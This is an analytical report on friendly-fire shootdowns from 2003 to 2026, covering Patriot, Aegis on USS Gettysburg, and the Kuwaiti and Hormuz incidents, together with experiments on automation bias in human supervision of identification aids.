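On the night of 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two US Navy F/A-18s back to their carrier from central Iraq. According to Central Command's findings, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery near Karbala reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was under attack. The matching reports made all three crews more confident that they were seeing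 a missile.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) adds details from unnamed Army sources. Riggs, a television reporter, had travelled with the second battery's battalion but left before the shootdown. His sources said the battery's screen showed a missile with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position, and that the missile's symbol indicated several batteries were tracking it.

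The tactical director in the command centre then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the director meant only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the order had the same effect as an order to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Two missiles left the launchers, and White was killed.

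The Washington Post describes an order to launch two missiles, but Riggs's sources agree with Hawley that the order was to ready the launchers. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports Central Command's finding that proper procedures for obtaining launch status "were violated".

The crew had only seconds before the predicted impact, but an operator could have checked the track's speed by pressing a tab, without calling anyone. The speed would have shown whether the track was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The crew fired their missiles before anyone had read it.

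That check might not have saved White, because the track may not have come from his aircraft. Central Command concluded that the crews had mistaken his aircraft for a missile, in which case its speed could have exposed the error. Hawley believes that electromagnetic interference had created a track where there was no object, and such a track might have shown a missile's speed. The interceptor flew towards the supposed missile, switched on its own seeker, and found the F/A-18 instead.

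If Hawley is right, White was a bystander, like the helicopter pilot in the earlier example. Deconfliction could then have saved him even though the crews had misidentified the track. Riggs's sources say the batteries' radars were clearly showing friendly aircraft in the region at the time, so a check of the interceptor's path might have found one of them.

The other F/A-18 narrowly escaped. According to Riggs, it changed from "unknown" to "ballistic missile" on the screen of another battery, about 160 kilometres to the south. That battery's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to examine the flight data. The next day, 15 ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had killed White. Its officers had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed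 these tracks were friendly aircraft. If so, the officers were right to hold fire, but a real missile among the 15 would have got through.

Nobody can settle all of this from the battalion's records, because its data recorders were not working. But the Army already knew that false tracks occurred. Riggs had seen them before the invasion. One nearly led a crew in Kuwait to shoot down an F/A-18, but an employee of the manufacturer, Raytheon, ran in shouting at them not to fire. An internal Army report found that a battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the war, and that nobody had warned the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

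### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

A Defense Science Board task force examined Patriot's record from August 2003 to June 2004. The full report is classified, but the published summary identifies three shortfalls.

Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. One possible explanation is that aircraft transponders were overloaded. An Army briefing described by Government Executive said this had happened in earlier tests, when too many interrogators queried the same aircraft. A crew that gets no reply will naturally query the aircraft again, but if every battery does this, fewer may get a reply.

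The scale of the war made even rare failures dangerous. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and about 60 Patriot fire units (batteries with their own radar and launchers) were in the region. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to misidentify a friend. The true number was lower, since no aircraft flew past every unit, though the task force also put it in the millions. The two shootdowns look very different depending on what they are measured against:

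| Compared with | Total | Share that ended in a friendly shootdown |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 11 | 18%, or about 1 in 6 |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible observations of friendly aircraft | Up to 2.5 million | About 1 in 1.2 million |

A very low error rate per observation produced a high error rate per engagement because there were so few real targets. The batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, and the task force put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to one, the figure used in the earlier firing calculation.

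The second shortfall was the lack of a shared picture of the air. The task force found that the communication links, the ability to match tracks and the overall design needed for one were missing, although people tended to assume that Patriot, AWACS aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with only a weak link even to its own battalion.

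This describes the Tornado case well, but in the F/A-18 case the batteries were connected, and the connection helped spread the mistake. Two Patriot radars with the same software can make the same error, so a report from an AWACS crew that had followed White's flight would have been more useful than a third Patriot report.

The third shortfall was how crews operated the system. The procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force accepted that heavy missile attacks would require this design. In Iraq, however, the nine engagements were spread over 30 days, while many friendly aircraft were flying. The task force wanted operators to have more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to Mode 4 and for safe return corridors.

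### Nine missiles engaged

Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The task force conservatively counted eight of these engagements as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Boese reports that crews held fire on another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land.

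The targets were in some ways easier than the Scuds of 1991 because they were fairly slow and did not break up in flight. But they had short ranges, and crews were trying to destroy them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads. Intelligence officers had warned of chemical attacks around Karbala, where White died.

The task force expected later wars to be harder, with Patriot fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time. Despite his criticism, Hawley agrees that crews need a high degree of automation when many ballistic missiles arrive together, because an operator who insists on controlling each step could be overwhelmed.

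### Crews trained to trust the screen

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He considered two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 11 engagements unacceptable. Hawley's team read the investigators' documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

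Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions others had made years earlier. Patriot's designers automated one task after another without working out what the operators would still have to do, or whether people could do it. The operators' job became catching the computer's mistakes. Tests showed that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, and software upgrades did not fully solve the problem. This information never reached the training courses, so crews were not taught to recognise the mistakes. Instead, they learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. They practised set routines, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the most important positions.

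The Army's own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". It also recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because he had not stopped the missiles after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army taught them. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

Hawley had a stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training or the trust it encouraged. Training does not explain everything. The officers who spared the second F/A-18 belonged to the same force and had orders to fire, but they had more time to question what the screen showed.

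### The changes after 2003

After White's death, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units then needed specific permission for each shot, which Hawley considered impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Trench Art reports that commanders also barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes, and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF because it was more reliable. This reduced the risk of misidentifying friendly aircraft, but made it easier for an enemy to copy the code and pass as friendly.

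The British changes focused on detecting transponder failures early. The commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to work for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

The US Army developed new Patriot software to correct many of the faults. It also tested a larger control team at battalion level because it reasoned that two people in a van could no longer manage an engagement alone. Hawley's team observed the test in 2006. Friendly shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, as were the conditions that lead to them, including lost network connections and wrongly matched tracks. The crews were poorly prepared, which made it difficult to separate the faults of the new system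 from those of the training. Army evaluators concluded that the new version required more of operators than the current training standard provided.

By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could make mistakes. It had added more oversight of decisions to fire, and its courses included cases like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question the computer's label. The Air Force still held the authority to fire. But Hawley found that training was not substantially longer and that most changes were additions to old courses. Crew members still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. He warned that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control. Tests of new Patriot software still produced mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when unscripted events put crews in situations they had never practised.

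## Friendly aircraft shot down over the Red Sea in 2024 and the Gulf in 2026

In December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two US Navy jets, even though they had many more sources of information than the few available to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003. These included the ship's powerful radar, an airborne radar, IFF, Link 16 and voice circuits to the carrier where the jets were landing. Several of the sources were faulty, and the people on duty did not know about the most important fault.

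The *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for a strike group made up of the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts. The group was fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed group in Yemen that was attacking ships in the Red Sea. According to the American Homefront Project (2025), a public radio reporting project, the cruiser had the latest version of Aegis, which tracks objects in the air and controls the ship's weapons. Aegis is highly automated, but in this case the captain decided to fire. Press accounts of the Navy's investigation describe software faults in Aegis, and none mentions a language model or a trained classifier.

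### Two missiles in about a minute

On 21 December the strike group first attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crews expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes a US official who said the strike group had shot down two drones and two missiles and had reports of more drones in the air. Another missile was therefore a real possibility.

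Air Force Times puts both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Universal Time, which was early on 22 December in the Red Sea. The first target was an F/A-18F Super Hornet that had been refuelling other jets and was coming in to land. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the jet's two crew members watched the cruiser launch a missile and assumed it was meant for a Houthi weapon. The missile then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it destroyed their aircraft.

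A second Super Hornet was about a minute behind. Its pilot used the afterburners to try to outrun the next missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. They also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. Nobody was seriously hurt.

### How the sources failed

The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with heavy redactions. Nearly every source that could have identified the jets had a problem:

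| Source | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults of several kinds, over several weeks |
| Link 16 | Poor performance for weeks, an outage from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. that evening, and a problem with self-reported positions |
| The cruiser's main radar | Reduced coverage while the ship's helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
| The E-2D Hawkeye, an aircraft that carries a large radar | Problems with its radar |
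| Knowledge of who was still flying | A belief on the cruiser that every friendly aircraft had landed |
| The plan for the night | No part for the cruiser in planning the strikes, and an air defence briefing that did not reach every unit |

Crew members told investigators about several IFF faults: old replies stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and the system failed to match replies with tracks from CEC, a network through which ships and aircraft combine their radar data. An old reply can show a friendly aircraft in a place it has already left. When a reply is not matched, the same jet can appear as both a friendly symbol and an "unknown" track beside it.

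The Link 16 network came back more than two hours before the crew fired, so the outage alone doesn't explain the shootdown. But investigators also listed a fault with PPLI, the messages in which units report their own positions, so the jets' reports may have been missing or unreliable even after the network returned. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, reports that early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that connects the cruiser with other units. The problems affected identification, tracking and weapons coordination.

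The helicopter landing may have made the crew lose their best evidence that the jet was friendly. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on a naval blog, explains that a cruiser shuts down a large part of its radar during such a landing to avoid harming the helicopter. It also says that at least one operator had already received a positive IFF reply from the jet that the ship later shot down. The main news reports on the investigation don't mention this reply, so it is less certain than the other failures. If the post is right, the jet may have reappeared as a new track, without its old identity, when the radar returned to full coverage. The controllers watching the Black Hawks over Iraq in 1994 also received friendly replies that didn't prevent the attack.

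The cruiser's crew also had little recent practice with the rest of the group. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it in the Red Sea just days before the shootdown. When commanders reassigned some of the returning strike jets to defend the ships, the *Gettysburg*'s captain was surprised and called his superiors to raise concerns. The crew would have had a better idea of which jets were still in the air if it had helped plan the flights.

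### The fault that the watch did not know about

While the jets were returning, a new shift took over in the cruiser's combat information centre, where the crew track aircraft and control weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. The jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. Others on the ship had known about the failures, but TWZ reports that they did not properly pass this up the chain of command.

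This was probably the most damaging gap, because how strongly a missing reply suggests an attacker depends on whether the equipment works. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten friendly aircraft approach the carrier for every attacker, that one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to reply when the equipment works, and that attackers never reply.

| Condition of the IFF equipment | Friends that appear silent | Friends per attacker among silent tracks |
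|---|---|---|
| Working | 1% | 0.1 |
| Losing half of all replies | About 50% | About 5 |
| Losing every reply | 100% | 10 |

If shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting an attacker through are equally bad, the crew should fire in the first case and hold fire in the other two, even though the screen looks the same in all three. Knowing about the fault gives the crew a reason to ask the carrier before firing. Otherwise, the crew will treat the silence as strong evidence of a missile.

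The belief that every aircraft had landed made this worse. A crew who were 99 per cent sure of it would start by expecting about 0.1 friends per attacker instead of ten, and might fire even if they knew that IFF had failed. But if their confidence came partly from a screen with no friendly symbols on it, the same faulty equipment had produced both the empty screen and the missing IFF reply, and learning about the fault should have made them trust both less. Working IFF was also the most likely way to correct a wrong count, since a reply from a jet that had supposedly landed would have revealed the mistake at once.

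### The calls to stop

The strike group's legal adviser was among the first to notice a problem. At 11:25, according to Air Force Times, the adviser saw friendly symbols on what the display had previously shown as an enemy missile. Someone then called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

The strike group had a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders saw the danger too late to prevent the shootdown. TWZ reports confusion about what the cruiser was firing at, and says that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The battle watch captain, the officer running the group's watch, gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes after the first report.

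A faster order might not have prevented the attack on the second jet, because the cruiser launched both missiles within about a minute. But investigators concluded that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The third aircraft remained at risk for longer. Once one "missile" had turned out to be a friendly jet, the crew had good reason to doubt every similar track from the same direction, since the same faults could have affected them all.

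### What the investigators concluded, and what the Navy repaired

The investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain, and "neither reasonable nor prudent". They accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. He had lost awareness of the wider situation, and his team could not help him regain it. They found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not challenge the decision forcefully enough. Fatigue may also have contributed.

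The published excerpts mention "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly, but do not list them all. Speed and height may have been among them, because a jet slows down to land, unlike an anti-ship cruise missile. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that people throughout the chain of command relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

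The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. It leaves out the faults in IFF, Link 16 and the radars, which are also among the causes given in the full investigation. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that better-trained people would have been enough to prevent the misidentification.

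Navy officials were more open about the equipment when they spoke to reporters. They said they had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. One of them acknowledged that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board", so other ships fighting in the same waters could have had the same fault. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in sustained combat operations by then. The official said the software repairs were still under way in December 2025, along with 15 training initiatives.

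Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. He thought an accurate assessment would have made people more willing to question what they saw. Some of the aircrew had earlier shared their accounts with squadron mates, and a third party posted them online. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be acting to prevent another shootdown.

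### What an automated check would have needed on the *Gettysburg*

A program that combined the cruiser's sources without knowing whether they were reliable would probably have made the same mistake, only faster. It would have received no valid reply, no usable position report and a list that showed every friendly aircraft on deck, so "clear" would have been a reasonable output.

To do better, the program would have needed a measure of how well IFF was working, such as the share of known friendly aircraft whose replies reached the screen over, say, the past ten minutes. If the carrier had 12 jets in the air and the cruiser was showing replies from five, the program should give very little weight to a missing reply. The time of the last valid reply is not enough when a fault is intermittent, because one jet's reply may appear just before another's goes missing.

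It would also have needed a count from the carrier, whose crew knew how many jets had taken off and landed. If 20 had left and 17 were back on deck, three were still flying. Several unknown tracks approaching the carrier would then have been a strong reason to hold fire and ask, although the count would not have identified any particular track. The count would not have depended on the cruiser's IFF or Link 16 equipment, provided somebody could send it by voice when the network failed.

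If the jet had sent a friendly reply earlier, the program should have kept that reply linked to the jet, or at least to the area the jet could have reached while radar coverage was reduced. It should then have reported any new track in that area, at a similar height, as a "possible friend" rather than "unknown".

Holding fire would still have been risky with these inputs, because a real cruise missile could follow the jets in and thousands of people serve on an aircraft carrier. The program would have had to compare each track's speed and height with those of a landing jet within seconds. But the investigators' finding that there was enough time suggests that it was possible to question the carrier before at least the first shot.

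### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Much less is public about the three American F-15E fighters lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, three days into a US war with Iran. They were supporting the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), says Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot them down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

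CENTCOM did not specify what kind of weapon hit the jets, and "air defences" can mean ground-based missile batteries or fighters. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with the initial reports, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ repeated this account in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* but could not confirm it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported similar information in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, citing its own unnamed sources, who said ground fire was no longer the leading theory. CENTCOM declined to comment because of the investigation.

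The condition of the wreckage and crews fits this account but does not prove it. Images appeared to show one jet falling with smoke and fire coming from its tail. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that the safe ejection of six crew members suggested the jets were hit from behind, probably by heat-seeking missiles with fairly small warheads.

The Kuwaiti pilot's alleged decision to fire is harder to explain. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) points out that both types of aircraft carry IFF. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had theirs switched on. The former pilot said that a missing friendly reply alone doesn't justify firing, and that the pilot should then identify the aircraft by eye.

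The Kuwaitis had reasons to expect an attack. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. According to the defence publication Janes, three Iranian pilots claimed on state television in June that they had bombed an American base in Kuwait on the second day of the war, flying two F-5 jets below 15 metres to avoid detection. They said the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. Iranian state television has an obvious interest in promoting that story, and the F-15Es were not shot down until the next day. But the raid, if it happened, could have made Kuwaiti pilots more suspicious of any jet they did not recognise.

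One mistake would have been enough for all three shots if the Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot wrongly labelled the whole formation as hostile. The F-15 pilots who shot down the two Black Hawks in 1994 had misidentified both helicopters together. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* calls it highly improbable that a pilot would make the same mistake three times, especially at close range. That would be true if the pilot had identified each jet separately.

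Later reports have not settled the cause. The Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior* reports that both countries opened investigations. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that in September, data from the US Congressional Research Service still counted the jets as friendly-fire losses. Neither country appears to have published its findings by early December 2026.

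If a Kuwaiti fighter did fire, an automated check would have needed either a valid IFF reply or the Americans' live positions and flight schedule, sent to the Kuwaiti cockpit. A camera could also have helped. Iran has no F-15s, so confident recognition of the type by a program would have been a strong reason to recommend "hold". None of this would have mattered if the pilot could fire without consulting the check. If a missile battery fired instead, its check would have needed the same information about the Americans, along with evidence that the tracks were aircraft rather than missiles.

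### The claim that AI was to blame

Three days after the shootdown, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) presented it as a sign of "the peril of AI systems". The article linked the shootdown to a dispute between the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the AI company Anthropic over weapons that could kill without human input. It also asked why Patriot's software would confuse an F-15 with a ballistic missile, and whether the crew or the software failed to recognise the jets' IFF signals.

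Those questions would be relevant if a Patriot battery had fired. The magazine wrote that the general consensus pointed to Patriot, but the Wall Street Journal and Air & Space Forces Magazine had already reported that a fighter pilot launched the missiles. If their sources are right, the only equipment known to be involved is the fighter, its weapons and its IFF. Nothing published indicates that an AI system identified the F-15Es or recommended the attack.

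Even a Patriot launch would not have been evidence about modern AI, because Patriot's older automatic functions follow fixed rules. Kuwaiti or American forces could have been using an undisclosed AI tool at some stage, but the same is true of almost any recent military incident, so that possibility is no reason to blame AI. New Lines Magazine concedes that the public may never learn whether the cause was software, human error or both.

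The *Gettysburg* investigation better supports its broader concern about people trusting automated identification, because it documented both the faults and the misplaced trust. That case also involved older automation, and a human captain gave the order.

### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman, and its pilot ejected and survived. CENTCOM at first announced only an emergency ejection. It gave its first public explanation two days later, according to Pitas and Lang (2026) in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that CENTCOM's preliminary assessment attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Iranian forces had just launched several drones and missiles at merchant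 ships and American forces in the area. Slayton notes it was unclear whether anything had directly hit the F-16. The full investigation continues.

CENTCOM's statement does not identify the other aircraft. The New York Times had earlier reported that the leading theory was a shot from a second F-16. According to DeCamp's summary of that report in *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (2026), the second pilot may have been aiming at an Iranian cruise missile without realising that their aircraft had locked onto the other F-16. Officials were also considering an Iranian air defence missile at that point, but CENTCOM's later assessment contradicts that explanation. An Iranian military spokesman also blamed American misidentification. None of these accounts attributes the loss to AI.

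If the cruise missile theory is correct, the pilot may have identified the intended target correctly and then fired at something else. A check that examined only the cruise missile would have correctly returned "hostile". To save the F-16, the check would have had to compare the position of whatever the radar had locked onto with the positions of nearby friendly aircraft.

Comparing heights might have been enough to reveal the error. If, to use invented figures, the cruise missile was flying at 50 metres and the friendly F-16 at 5,000, a program that read the height of the locked object would have found it almost five kilometres above the target the pilot had chosen. The program could then have sent an IFF interrogation to the locked object and withheld "clear" until that object matched the chosen target. A lock can move from one object to another, so the program would have had to repeat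 the comparison immediately before launch and, if the pilot could still redirect or disable the fired missile, during its flight.

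## How people supervise an automated check

Armed forces often rely on a person to catch an automated system's mistakes. If a decision aid wrongly reports that no friendly forces are at risk, the officer who has to approve the shot can still refuse. This safeguard works only if the officer notices the mistake. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias.

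### How often people accept wrong advice

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, cadets gave an answer, received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

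The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the five easier rounds, everyone could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. These are the results for AI advice in those rounds:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
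| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the best guide to how often an approver would go along with a false clear, because it leaves out the rounds in which the advice was right. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. But it probably understates the problem, because some people had already chosen the wrong answer before the advice confirmed it, so they had no right answer to abandon. If people were as accurate as they had been during practice, wrong advice made the cadets abandon a right answer about 11 per cent of the time, and the public about 35 per cent.

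Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI explain the difference, but the comparison can't establish this. The cadets all came from one country's army and did the task three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also much better at the task than the public, who did little better than guessing. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. Neither had a measurable effect of its own, so there is no sign that knowing more about AI protected the cadets.

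People's background in AI did matter in the larger experiment that supplied the comparison group. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries, and scored each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, while people who know more understand its limits.

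Some of those changes were corrections, so the percentages measure how much the advice influenced people rather than how often it misled them. Still, if soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make them trust a decision aid more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

### Following random advice

In the nine-country experiment, people who did worse in the practice rounds changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

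Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 students carry out a deliberately difficult task in simulated drone strikes. In each round, the student saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The student answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

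When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification 58 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent, little better than guessing. When Holbrook and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 423 adults, people changed their identification 67 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their identification in 68 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65 per cent of those with a machine that showed its advice in a text box.

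The participants had some excuse for relying on the robot's advice. They didn't know that it was random, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. On average they rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, and the online group thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Taking advice from a more capable partner is sensible when you are close to guessing. But they were wrong to assume that the robot was capable, since it had told them it could be wrong and it disagreed with them half the time. An officer facing a track that nobody can identify is in a similar position if the aid's record is unknown.

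The robot's agreement also misled people. Those who kept their answer after it agreed became about 16 points more confident, although the agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right. An operator's confidence may therefore partly reflect the aid's output, and a commander who treats the two as independent evidence may count that output twice.

Participants were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". This is mildly reassuring for friendly-force checks, because a mistaken clearance to fire may persuade fewer people than a mistaken instruction to hold fire. But the researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and nobody was attacking them, whereas a crew that believes a missile is coming has a much stronger reason to fire.

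### Reading "unknown"

The West Point experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. People can also make errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A false clear can cause either error, since the system may state that the airspace is clear or may only show no friendly symbol.

Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested how people use this second kind of information. Their 24 volunteers were staff and students at a Canadian defence laboratory and people from local universities. They guarded a checkpoint in a modified video game and had to shoot only enemies. In some rounds they had an IFF device on the rifle, with a light that turned blue for a friend and stayed dark for anyone else. In others they could call up a map with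 a blue dot for each friendly soldier. The volunteers shot more enemies and fewer friends with either aid than with none, and neither aid was significantly better than the other.

In this game, an unlit light meant an enemy, because everyone was either a friend or an enemy and the device recognised every friend. Outside the game, a missing reply is ambiguous, and Bryant and Smith warn that people could misread it. Crews who practise only with working equipment may learn to treat "no reply" as "hostile", which would mislead them when the equipment fails.

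In a second experiment with the map, the researchers delayed the blue dots by ten seconds, so a soldier walking at 1.5 metres a second would have been 15 metres from the dot. Participants still shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies, but they shot at friends significantly more often and became more willing to shoot in general. The most likely explanation is that participants saw a figure with no dot beside it and concluded that it was an enemy. An air defence crew could make the same mistake when a friendly aircraft's reported position doesn't match its radar track.

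### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Bryant and Smith's participants shot at friends about as often after being told that the map was ten seconds behind as they had before the warning. The test was imperfect because the round with the warning always came after the one without it, so participants may already have noticed the delay or settled into a habit. Tiredness doesn't explain the result, since performance recovered in a final round without the delay. Even with a warning, people have to work out where each friend could have moved while deciding whether to shoot. A program could work out those positions for them and draw the growing circles described earlier.

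The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they said it was still being tested. The young members of the public responded about equally to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better judged. But the "tested" advisers were no more accurate, because the researchers had chosen right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions. An official statement that an aid has passed its tests could raise a crew's trust in the same way, whether or not the tests covered the conditions the crew is facing.

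A single reliability figure can also mislead. Suppose an aid recognises 95 per cent of friends, labels the rest "unknown", and never mistakes an enemy for a friend. If friends and enemies are equally common, about one "unknown" in 21 is a friend. If there are 20 friends for each enemy, half of the "unknowns" are friends, even though the aid is still "95 per cent reliable". The crew needs to know what proportion of the aircraft the aid labels "unknown" are friends in conditions like the present ones.

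Even basic reliability figures can be hard to get. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Jamieson, who studies aids that pick out targets for soldiers, says people don't want to tell his team how reliable their systems are "because that's sensitive information". Secrecy can keep an enemy from exploiting a weakness, but researchers without the figures can't test whether crews trust a particular aid too much.

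### Two ways of dividing the work

Patriot and Aegis have similar automatic functions, including a mode that fires unless someone intervenes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argue that the US Army and Navy organised their crews around these functions in opposite ways:

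| | Army, with Patriot | Navy, with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a track | Largely left to the computer | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Firing | Automatic by default, in guidance from 2002 | A preference for human decisions |
| Training | Repeated drills | Warnings that parts of the system can fail |
| Shootdowns the paper examines | Two friendly jets in 2003 | An Iranian airliner in 1988 |

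The paper, published in November 2024, concludes that the Army tended to rely on the machine and the Navy on people's judgement, and that both approaches can fail. A month later the *Gettysburg*, a Navy cruiser with Aegis, shot down an American jet.

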